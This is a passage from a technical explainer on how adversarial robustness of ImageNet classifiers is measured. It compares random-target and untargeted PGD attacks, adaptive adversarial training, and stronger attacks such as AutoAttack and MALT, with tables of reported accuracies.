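| ResNet-101 | 55.42% | 55.11% | 53.07% | 48.35% | 39.08% |
| ResNet-152 | 57.26% | 56.77% | 54.75% | 49.86% | 40.40% |

They don't state the number of test images, but they probably used all 50,000 validation images, because they took their protocol from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which uses all of them.

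Out of 1,000 photographs, the ResNet-50 classifies about 510 correctly without an attack and 491 under the attack at 8/255, so it keeps about 96% of its correct answers. The share is almost the same for the two deeper networks. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 gets only one fewer photograph in 1,000 right than it does without an attack. MadryLab's ResNet-50 keeps 41% of its correct answers at 8/255.

The same paper reports much larger drops on smaller images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), Balaji and colleagues trained at 8/255 and tested with untargeted PGD-1000 at 8/255. The accuracy of a ResNet-18, a shallower network of the same family, fell from 83.20% to 42.36% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.11% to 19.91% on CIFAR-100, so it kept 51% and 36% of its correct answers, respectively. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is unlikely to be so much easier to defend. The larger training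 budget may explain part of the 96%, but most of it probably comes from the switch to random targets.

### A separate budget for each image

The uniform models in that experiment were the baseline for a method called instance adaptive adversarial training, which gives each training image its own budget. The bird that turns into a deer within 8/255 needs a smaller budget than that, while other images keep their class under much larger changes. Nobody knows these limits in advance, so the method estimates them during training. On ImageNet it works like this:

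1. For the first 30 of 110 epochs (passes through the training data), the trainer uses 16/255 for every image. An untrained network answers at random, so starting with individual budgets would make them shrink rapidly.
2. After that, the trainer looks up the image's budget from the previous epoch and tries a PGD-10 attack with 4/255 more. If the model still gives the correct class, this larger budget becomes the new candidate.
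3. If the model fails, the trainer tries the old budget. The candidate is the old budget if the model now succeeds, and 4/255 less if it fails again.
4. The stored budget moves a fraction of the way towards the candidate, and never goes below 4/255.
5. The trainer attacks the image with PGD-30 at the new budget and updates the model on the result. If the model gets even the unaltered image wrong, it trains on the unaltered image instead.

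The fraction in the fourth step was 0.1 on CIFAR-10. With that value, the budget of an image at 16/255 rises to 16.4/255 if the image withstands an attack at 20/255, and falls to 15.6/255 if it fails at both 20/255 and 16/255. The average budget settled at around 11/255, and many of the images that ended up with small budgets also look ambiguous to a person.

The ImageNet models trained this way gave the following results under the same random-target PGD-1000 attack:

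| Network | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |
| ResNet-101 | 65.29% | 63.83% | 56.62% | 41.51% | 23.91% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.44% | 65.97% | 59.28% | 45.01% | 27.85% |

At 8/255 the adaptive models lead the uniform ones by 3.6 to 5.5 percentage points. At 12/255 they trail by 4.8 to 6.8 points, and at 16/255 by 13 to 15 points. Their lead at 8/255 comes from higher clean accuracy. The adaptive ResNet-50 keeps 87% of its correct answers at that budget, compared with 96% for the uniform model, but its clean accuracy is 11.7 points higher.

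It is unclear how much of this lead comes from choosing budgets image by image. The adaptive models may have trained at smaller budgets on average, which also tends to raise clean accuracy and lower accuracy under large attacks. A uniform model trained at 8/255 would have helped separate the two explanations, but the only uniform budget in the ImageNet experiment is 16/255. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where both methods started from 8/255 and the test was untargeted, the adaptive method gained 4 to 9 points of clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.7 points higher in one of four comparisons and 1.1 to 2.8 points lower in the other three. The method therefore seems to improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, but its lead at 8/255 on ImageNet might disappear under an untargeted test.

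The extra attacks also make training slower. The adaptive ResNet-152 took 94 hours to train on 128 GPUs, whereas Xie and colleagues trained a uniform ResNet-152 in about 52 hours on the same number of GPUs.

### How random targets became the ImageNet test

The reason for using targets goes back to Kurakin and colleagues, who wanted more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Two years later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a group of newly published defences. They used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they gave each of 1,000 random images a random target class. They reasoned that a targeted attack is strictly harder for the attacker and considered it a more meaningful measure, especially on ImageNet.

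Athalye and colleagues made their recommendation while trying to show that defences fail, but Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) applied it to their own defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They repeated the argument about similar breeds and used targeted attacks for both training and testing. They tested with budgets of up to 16/255 and at most 10 steps. Some attacks aimed at a random class and others at the class with the lowest predicted probability, and they reported the lowest accuracy that any attack produced.

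Xie and colleagues followed this work but used one uniformly random target per image. They trained with 30 attack steps at 16/255 and tested with up to 2,000. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) used the same settings. Balaji and colleagues did too, except that they tested at more budgets and with 1,000 steps. By late 2019, Gowal and colleagues described training against random targets at 16/255 as usual on ImageNet.

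The premise about similar classes is well supported. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examines 115,695 adversarial images that also fooled a model other than the one used to create them. In about 70% of cases, the wrong answer was one of the fooled model's top five classes for the original photograph. When the photograph showed a domesticated animal, the wrong answer was another domesticated animal 83.5% of the time, though only 123 of the 1,000 classes are domesticated animals.

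Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) argue in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that this doesn't justify testing a defence with random targets. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a chosen answer rather than any error. Its success therefore shows more about what an attacker can do, but a model that withstands only targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted ones. They add that the recommendation to use targets on ImageNet, which Athalye helped to write, was never meant to cover adversarial training or tests of whether a defence is secure.

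### Ten reachable classes out of 999

Suppose that a model correctly classifies a photograph of a husky, and that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could change the answer to any of 10 wrong classes but to none of the other 989. Gowal and colleagues call the reachable ones "confusing classes". An ideal untargeted attack, one that always finds an error if the budget allows any, succeeds on this photograph every time. An ideal random-target attack first draws one of the 999 wrong classes and can reach it only if it is one of the 10:

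$$\frac{10}{999}\approx 1.0\%$$

On 1,000 photographs like this one, the model's robust accuracy is zero, but the random-target attack reaches its target on only about 10 of them. Extra steps don't help when no perturbation within the budget can produce the target class. Xie and colleagues observed that their attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and Balaji and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about 500. These results suggest that more steps would add little against the targets the attack drew, but they don't rule out errors towards the other 998 wrong classes for each photograph.

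A targeted attack can also miss its target and still cause an error. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, write their attacks in terms of the scores that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_r$ that of the random target, the two attacks maximize

$$\text{random target: } z_r - z_y \qquad\qquad \text{untargeted: } \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

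Both attacks lower the score for the correct class, "husky". The random-target attack uses the rest of its budget to raise the score for a randomly chosen class, say "teapot", whereas the untargeted attack raises the score for whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. If the score for "husky" falls far enough, the model may predict "malamute" even though the attacker was aiming for "teapot".

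Xie and colleagues count that as an error. Their accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, regardless of the target, and Balaji and colleagues follow the same protocol. In the husky example, the measured accuracy could therefore be well below 99%. The accidental errors make the test somewhat stronger than you would expect from the 1%, but the attack isn't designed to cause them.

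Other papers report how often the attack reaches its target, and subtracting this success rate from 100% doesn't give the model's accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues report both numbers for a model released by Kannan and colleagues. At 16/255, the attack reached its random target on 98.6% of images, and the model gave the correct class on 0.6%. On the remaining 0.8%, it gave another wrong class.

This way of counting also weakens the original reason for random targets. If the aim is to ignore harmless confusions between breeds, "malamute" shouldn't count as an error, but it does. A single random draw would also miss the 10 confusing classes 99% of the time, even if they were all serious mistakes, such as "airplane". A test for serious mistakes would target every sufficiently different class in turn and count any success.

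### The same models under both kinds of attack

Qin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how much the choice matters. They ran untargeted and random-target attacks on the two ResNet-152 models that Xie and colleagues had published, one plain and one with extra denoising layers. They also trained their own models of both designs at 4/255. All the tests used the same 1,000 images, and each model faced attacks at its own training budget:

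| ResNet-152 model | Training and test budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, published | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Denoising, published | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Plain, newly trained | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Denoising, newly trained | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

Xie and colleagues had measured accuracies of 39.2% for their plain model and 42.6% for their denoising model under random-target PGD-2000 at 16/255. An untargeted attack at the same budget lowers these figures by about 33 and 35 points. The two teams used different images and versions of PGD, but the clean accuracies in their tests differ by less than two points, so the choice of images can't explain much of the drop.

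By these numbers, the plain model under a random-target attack at 16/255 roughly keeps the correct answer on about 39% of images, predicts the target class on about 40%, and gives another wrong answer on the remaining fifth or so. Some of the errors were there before the attack.

The contrast is even sharper at 4/255, where the untargeted attack removes 43% of the plain model's correct answers, while the random-target attack reaches its target on about 0.5% of images. By the reasoning of the husky example, if the random-target attack were ideal, this rate would mean that each image has about 5 reachable classes out of 999 on average. A random target would then almost always be unreachable, but an untargeted attack could still succeed on a large share of images. At 16/255, the random-target success rate of 40% implies an average of about 400 reachable classes by the same reasoning.

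These estimates are rough because real attacks miss some reachable classes and the two budgets involve different models. They fit the results for the uniform models of Balaji and colleagues, which lose almost nothing at 4/255, about 2 points at 8/255 and 15 to 17 points at 16/255. At small budgets, an attack can reach few of the random target classes.

Part of the collapse at 16/255 may come from the size of the budget. In the attacked images, Qin and colleagues saw what seemed to be parts of objects from other classes laid over the original. They suspect that 16/255 is too large for a sensible test, since the changes are no longer imperceptible. If some of those images really show two classes, 6.3% understates the model's robustness. But this doesn't explain the gap at 4/255, where the changes are only a quarter as large.

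The type of attack hardly matters for a model with almost no robustness. The model that scored 0.6% in Engstrom and colleagues' random-target test scored 0.1% in their untargeted test.

None of these papers tests the same model both ways at 8/255, but an earlier result sets a limit for one model. Liu and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 with denoising layers, almost certainly the one that Xie and colleagues published, and it scored 41.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. A model can't be more robust at 8/255 than at 4/255, so its robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most about 41%. The random-target test had given it a higher score, 42.6%, at the larger budget of 16/255.

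The plain ResNet-152 that scored 54.75% at 8/255 was trained in nearly the same way as Xie and colleagues' plain model, and the two score similarly against random-target attacks at 16/255 (40.40% and 39.2%). An untargeted attack at 8/255 would therefore probably lower the 54.75% by at least 10 points, and perhaps by far more.

### Comparing 49.11% with 19.52%

The 29.6-point difference between the two ResNet-50 figures doesn't isolate the effect of random targets, because one model was trained at 16/255 and the other at 8/255. In the ResNet-50 comparisons described earlier, doubling the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised accuracy at 8/255 by about 4 to 7 points. Doubling it again might raise accuracy further, or might lower it by making the model misclassify too many unaltered images.

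The models were also trained against different kinds of attack. Engstrom and colleagues point out that targeted training departs from the objective of Mądry and colleagues, because the attacker looks for the change that makes a particular wrong class more likely instead of the change that raises the loss most. The model then trains on easier examples, at least when the target is a random class that the attacker can't reach within the budget.

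The clean accuracies suggest that this matters. A larger training budget normally lowers clean accuracy, but the ResNet-50 trained on random targets at 16/255 has a clean accuracy of 50.99%, about 3 points above MadryLab's model, which trained on untargeted attacks at 8/255. Different training settings may be part of the reason, since another ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 reached 54.9%. That model scored 19.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so better clean accuracy alone doesn't bring a ResNet-50 close to 49%.

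The 49.11% is still a valid upper bound on that model's robust accuracy at 8/255, because every attacked image stayed within the budget and every wrong answer counted as an error. An untargeted attack on the same ResNet-50 would give a tighter bound and show how much of the 29.6-point difference comes from the test rather than the training.

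## How do stronger multi-step attacks find errors that plain PGD misses?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, but PGD can still miss errors within the perturbation budget. Its step size may be wrong, it may increase the loss without causing an error, or its starting point may lead it toward a class it can't reach within the budget. Most stronger attacks keep PGD's basic method and correct one or more of these faults.

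### Steps of the wrong size

Plain PGD uses a fixed step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested seven fixed sizes, from twice the perturbation budget down to a hundredth of it, on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with 1,000 steps per run. At every size, the loss tended to level off below the value that a variable step size could reach. Across a larger set of models, the best fixed size varied by model. Many of an attack's steps may therefore add nothing, which makes the number of steps a poor guide to its strength.

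Gowal and colleagues found that the usual fixed step size, about a tenth of epsilon, was never the best setting for any dataset or model they tried, including ImageNet. They normally start with Adam, an optimizer that scales each step using earlier gradients, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. The gain from tuning can be modest. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, tuning lowered the measured accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03% with the same 100 steps and 50 restarts.

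### A loss that rises without producing an error

PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss. The main alternative is the margin loss, which Qin and colleagues used for their untargeted attacks. If $z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, $p_i$ the probability it computes from the scores, and $y$ the correct class, the two losses are

$$\text{cross-entropy: } -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_i e^{z_i} \qquad\qquad \text{margin: } \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

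The margin loss is positive exactly when the model's answer is wrong. The cross-entropy loss can be high even when the answer is right, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class, and with 1,000 classes that probability can fall almost to 0.1% and still be the highest.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, compare two perturbations of the same image on a ten-class model at a budget of 8/255. The first lowers the correct class's probability to 30.25%, but no wrong class exceeds 20.24%, so the model still classifies the image correctly. The second leaves the correct class at 34.74% but raises a wrong class to 57.45%, so the model misclassifies the image. The cross-entropy loss is higher for the first (1.196) than for the second (1.057), so maximizing this loss favors the perturbation that fails. They found that PGD failed in this way on roughly 1.5% to 3% of images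 when attacking robust CIFAR-10 models.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows two further weaknesses:

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so on ImageNet the attack may push toward many classes at once. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, every $p_i$ in the sum is close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one in exact arithmetic, but computers round very small numbers to zero.

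For example, if the correct class leads the runner-up by 20 points of score, the runner-up's probability is about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic can store. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change any of the model's answers. But the lead becomes 200, and $e^{-200}$, about $10^{-87}$, is too small to store. The gradient is then zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model close to this state. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective. (This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks and make it look more robust than it is.)

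### A start that leads to the wrong class

The margin loss concentrates on one wrong class, the one with the highest score at the current point. That class may be a dead end. Gowal and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that has three classes and takes a single number as its input. The correct class is 0, and the attacker may change the input by any δ between −ε and ε. With ε = 1, these scores behave like the ones in their example:

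$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.4\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.7\,\delta$$

Class 1 comes closest to winning at δ = 1, where it is still 0.1 behind. Class 2 wins at δ = −1, where it is 0.2 ahead. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. If PGD starts to the right of zero, it follows class 1 up to δ = 1 and stops at an image that the model classifies correctly. If it starts to the left, it follows class 2 to δ = −1 and finds the error. A random start has a 50% chance of being on the left, so the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is

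$$1-(1-0.5)^2 = 75\%$$

Extra steps don't help, because the gradient on the right-hand side never points towards the error. Restarting more often does help, but many restarts are needed if good starting points are rare. In a harder version of the example, at least one of two runs finds the error only 25% of the time, so each run has about a 13% chance. It would take 21 runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

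Gowal and colleagues repeated the three-class experiment a million times with random linear classifiers. When an error existed, PGD with two runs found it 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when the attacker could reach both wrong classes, but only 92.39% of the time when the attacker could reach just one. The more robust a model is, the fewer classes an attacker can reach, so this weakness matters most when testing robust models.

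### A separate climb towards each wrong class

Their remedy is the MultiTargeted attack:

1. Choose a wrong class $t$ and a random starting point within the budget.
2. Run PGD on the loss $z_t - z_y$.
3. Count the image as an error if the model gives any wrong answer along the way, even if it isn't $t$.
4. Repeat with another $t$ until every wrong class has had its turn.

MultiTargeted uses the same loss as a random-target attack, but it targets each class in turn instead of picking one at random. When it targets class 2 in the three-class example, the loss rises in a straight line to the left from every starting point, so the attack succeeds every time.

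Gowal and colleagues prove a general version of this result under two conditions. The set of allowed images must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and an L-infinity budget satisfies this. The model must also be linear on that set, so that its scores are $Wx' + b$ with the same $W$ and $b$ for every allowed image $x'$. If the model has $C$ classes, MultiTargeted then finds an optimal attack within $C-1$ restarts, provided each climb runs to its end.

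Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is a linear function, and a linear function on a convex set has no lower peaks where an attack can get stuck. The end point with the largest difference among the $C-1$ is therefore the worst perturbation for the model. The margin loss takes the maximum of all these functions, and that maximum can have several peaks of different heights.

Deep networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Gowal and colleagues construct some cases in which plain PGD is more likely to succeed and others in which MultiTargeted is more likely to. They expect MultiTargeted to work well on adversarially trained models because earlier studies found these to be close to linear around the training images. Their results on two models from Mądry and colleagues fit this expectation. With equal numbers of gradient evaluations, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy more than plain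 PGD on the CIFAR-10 model (44.05% against 44.51%), but plain PGD reduced it more on the MNIST model (88.21% against 88.43%), which is much less linear.

Targeting every wrong class takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. With 200 steps and one start per target, 999 targets need 199,800 gradient evaluations per image. The attack can instead target only the highest-scoring wrong classes, but this gives up the guarantee that comes from trying them all.

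### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. It addresses all three faults and requires no tuning. It combines two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two other kinds of attack, FAB and Square.

APGD first computes the point $u$ that an ordinary PGD step would reach, then mixes that move with the previous one:

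$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(u - x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t} - x^{t-1})\big)$$

If a pixel value has just risen from 118 to 122 with a step size of 4, and the gradient then turns negative, plain PGD returns the value to 118. APGD changes it by 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 4 = −2, to 120. This momentum keeps single reversals from undoing earlier progress, which is useful while the steps are large.

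APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, which at 8/255 is 16/255, the full width of the allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it reviews the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the previous review left the size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, the run resumes from the best point so far. The attack therefore searches widely at first and refines its best candidate later, and it takes large steps for longer on models where the loss keeps rising.

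One version of APGD climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another name for the scores:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose "husky", the correct class, has a score of 12, "malamute" 10 and the next class 7. The loss is −(12 − 10)/(12 − 7) = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 10 gives −20/50, which is still −0.4 because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged. Rescaling therefore can't make the gradient vanish as it can with cross-entropy. Like the margin loss, DLR is positive only when the answer is wrong.

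AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss:

$$\text{targeted DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator includes the fourth score because the target may be the class in third place. The original denominator would then equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, rather than the highest loss within a fixed budget. At each step it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is no larger than the budget. It needs the gradients of the class scores but not of the cross-entropy loss, and Croce and Hein report that it can work on models with masked gradients.

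Square uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve the attack's loss, which requires only the model's scores. It can therefore find errors in a model whose gradients are useless to the other attacks.

The standard version has one run of each untargeted part and one run per target for the targeted parts, with no extra restarts. The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count the cost for an image that withstands everything. A forward pass computes the scores and a backward pass computes a gradient:

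| Part | Runs | Steps per run | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 | 100 | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

Nine targets are less than 1% of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet. The model can still predict one of the other 990, but no targeted run optimizes for them.

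Targeting even nine classes clearly lowers measured accuracy. On 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, Croce and Hein measured 32.0% accuracy for MadryLab's ResNet-50 against APGD with the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts. The version with nine targets lowered this to 27.7%, though it also used almost twice as many steps. All four parts together gave 27.6%, so the other three broke only one more image. *MixedNUTS* (2024), a paper on combining accurate and robust classifiers, likewise reports that FAB and Square are much slower than APGD and rarely succeed where it fails. Reducing the attack can still affect the result. The accuracies in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), measured without FAB and with fewer steps, are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

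An attack's strength also depends on how it is implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a comparison of 102 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The original implementation of APGD was among the strongest, but the version in ART, a popular library, performed drastically worse.

### What later attacks change

Attacks published between 2020 and 2023 varied PGD's starting points, alternated between losses or used the network's intermediate layers, according to the survey in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). More recent attacks choose better targets or use better losses.

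MALT, the attack of Melamed and colleagues, keeps APGD and changes its targets. The class with the second-highest score isn't necessarily the easiest to reach, because scores change at different speeds as the image changes. MALT estimates how far away each wrong class $j$ is by dividing the gap in score by the rate at which it can close:

$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert}$$

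MALT ranks wrong classes by distance, which is the gap in score divided by the rate at which that gap closes as the image changes. If "husky" leads "malamute" by 2 and the gap closes at a rate of 0.5, the distance is 4. If "husky" leads "dogsled" by 3 and the gap closes at a rate of 1.5, the distance is 2, so "dogsled" is the better target despite its lower score. MALT computes this distance for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and attacks the nine nearest. In two of the ImageNet examples where MALT succeeded and AutoAttack failed, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

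The estimate is exact for linear models when perturbations are measured by Euclidean length. For real networks under an L-infinity budget, it is only a guide. It may be less accurate at 8/255 than at the 4/255 that Melamed and colleagues tested, because it requires the model to stay nearly linear over twice the distance.

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) of Xie, Zheng and colleagues changes the loss. It climbs $p_m - p_y$, where $m$ is the most probable wrong class. The gradient of this loss is

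$$p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_m\,\nabla_x(\log p_m)$$

The left-hand term is the cross-entropy gradient, which pushes up many wrong classes, and the right-hand term pushes up only class $m$. As $m$ catches up with the correct class, the attack concentrates more on $m$. PMA optimizes one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps and their difference for the rest. On 11 ImageNet models at 4/255, changing only the loss in PGD-100 lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points compared with the best of the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses. But this loss depends on probabilities, so its gradient also vanishes when a model gives one class nearly all the probability.

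SDM (Sequential Difference Maximization) also tries to make a wrong class more probable than the correct one, but does so in stages. The first 10 steps lower the probability of the correct class. Four more stages of 10 steps each lower the probability of the second, third, fourth and fifth most probable classes in turn, which leaves more probability for the leading wrong class. The standard 100-step run goes through this sequence twice.

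The table compares these attacks with AutoAttack on the same ImageNet models. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The gradient evaluations are the number used on each image that withstands the whole attack. AutoAttack uses 1,900 on such an image.

| Attack | Models | Test budget | Accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALT | 5 | 4/255 | 0.02 to 0.06 points lower | 1,000 |
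| PMA | 11 | 4/255 | 0.08 to 0.34 points higher | 100 |
| PMA plus targeted APGD | 11 | 4/255 | 0.03 to 0.09 points lower | 1,000 |
| SDM | 1 | 8/255 | 0.21 points higher | 100 |

The gains in strength are tiny. MALT's tests appear to use the 5,000 RobustBench images, so 0.02 to 0.06 points is one to three images. By comparison, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), AutoAttack gave accuracies 2 to 6 points lower than PGD-100 did for most of 17 ImageNet models, tested at 4/255 on 1,000 images.

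The savings in time are much larger. MALT ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack. PMA alone took about 3% of AutoAttack's time, and PMA with targeted APGD took about 25%. SDM needed 3.12 GPU-hours for a robust Swin-L, against 111.92 for AutoAttack. Only the SDM comparison was made at 8/255. Liu, Hu and colleagues report its results as the share of images the model gets wrong, including those it gets wrong without an attack. Converted to accuracy, their results are 29.48% under AutoAttack, 29.69% under SDM and 31.95% under APGD alone. A single well-designed attack can therefore nearly match AutoAttack in far less time on a model like this one, though one model is thin evidence about 8/255 in general.

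Several newer attacks end up within a fraction of a point of AutoAttack on these models, which is some evidence that AutoAttack is already close to the true worst case. When Melamed and colleagues had MALT rank all of the classes instead of the top 100, the accuracy of their Swin-L stayed at 59.84%, which suggests that the lower-scoring classes held few additional errors. But all of these attacks follow gradients from a small number of starting points, so they could miss the same errors.

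Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack doesn't measure how far its result is from the worst case. They run a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, and use the best result for each image as a reference. They then build smaller combinations of attacks that come as close to this reference as possible within a fixed number of forward and backward passes. Their L-infinity combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The score covers the whole range of perturbation sizes, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy at 8/255, and the reference is only the best result from known attacks.

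## How large is the measured gap between weaker and stronger tests?

Adding steps to a PGD attack usually lowers the measured accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet models by less than half a percentage point. Replacing PGD-100 with AutoAttack lowers it by 1 to 6 points, most often by 2 to 4. An attack poorly suited to the task can overstate accuracy by more than 10 points. Most of these comparisons use 4/255, so the gap at 8/255 is partly an estimate.

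### Twenty steps against a hundred

MadryLab ran every test of its ResNet-50 models twice, once with a 20-step attack and once with a 100-step attack. The 20-step attack takes steps five times as large, so both can move a pixel value equally far, but the 100-step attack follows changes in the loss gradient more closely.

| Training budget | Test budget | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Fall in points | Fall as share of PGD-20 figure |
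|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 4/255 | 33.06% | 33.03% | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 33.58% | 33.38% | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 19.63% | 19.52% | 0.11 | 0.6% |
| 4/255 | 8/255 | 13.13% | 12.73% | 0.40 | 3.0% |
| 8/255 | 16/255 | 5.00% | 4.82% | 0.18 | 3.6% |
| 4/255 | 16/255 | 1.53% | 1.37% | 0.16 | 10.5% |

For the model trained and tested at 8/255, the extra 80 steps break about one more image in 900. They matter more when the test budget exceeds the training budget. The last column rises from 0.6% when the budgets are equal to about 3% when the test budget is twice the training budget and 10.5% when it is four times as large. MadryLab's CIFAR-10 model follows the same pattern, losing 0.4% of its PGD-20 accuracy at its training budget and 2.8% at twice that budget. One plausible reason is that adversarial training smooths the loss only within the training budget, so an attack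 beyond that budget needs finer steps.

MadryLab didn't try more than 100 steps because the 20-step and 100-step results were so close. That is good evidence that PGD can't lower the measured accuracy much further, but other attacks can. For what appears to be the same ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and Liu and colleagues measured 30.9%. Each used only 1,000 images, so either figure could be off by almost three points. Their average is still about 4 points below the PGD-100 figure of 33.38%, whereas going from 20 PGD steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

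A CIFAR-10 model shows more clearly how little the step count reveals about an attack's strength. The model's developers trained it with a method called TRADES and reported 56.53% accuracy against a plain 1,000-step attack at a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD and split 1,000 steps into 20 runs of 50, which lowered the accuracy to 54.05%. Using 180 times as much computation, in 180 runs of 1,000 steps, lowered it only to 53.70%. The MultiTargeted attack lowered it to 53.07% with the same computation as that last test.

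### From ten steps of PGD to AutoAttack

Short PGD attacks are common in ImageNet papers because they are cheap. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, describe a case where one of them picked the wrong model. They had trained two sizes of XCiT on one-step attacks at 4/255, and they tested both at 4/255 on the 5,000 RobustBench images:

| Model | Parameters | PGD-10 | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
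|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-M12 | 46 million | 51.50% | 47.58% | 45.24% |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 million | 52.22% | 46.14% | 43.78% |

Under PGD-10, the larger model, XCiT-L12, is 0.7 points more accurate than the smaller one. Under APGD, the first attack in AutoAttack, it is 1.4 points less accurate, and the gap is almost the same under the full AutoAttack. In response, Debenedetti and colleagues retrained XCiT-L12 on two-step attacks, which raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.60%, above the smaller model's.

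The PGD-10 figures are 6.3 and 8.4 points too high by the standard of AutoAttack. Most of that difference disappears when APGD replaces PGD-10, although both attacks normally climb the same loss. APGD takes 100 steps in place of 10 and adjusts their size as it goes, and these results don't separate the two effects. The remaining 2.3 or 2.4 points come from the rest of AutoAttack, probably from the version of APGD that targets nine wrong classes. In a check on an XCiT model, Debenedetti and colleagues found that FAB broke only one image that the two APGD attacks had missed, and that Square broke none. (They seem to describe the smallest model, XCiT-S12, but the number of surviving images they give, 2,344 of 5,000, doesn't match its reported accuracy of 41.78%.)

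One-step tests are even cruder. Singh and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and used a quick attack to choose the most robust one. A single APGD step was enough for their small models, but several versions of the medium and large models scored almost the same against one step, so they used ten steps for those models.

### PGD-100 against AutoAttack at 4/255

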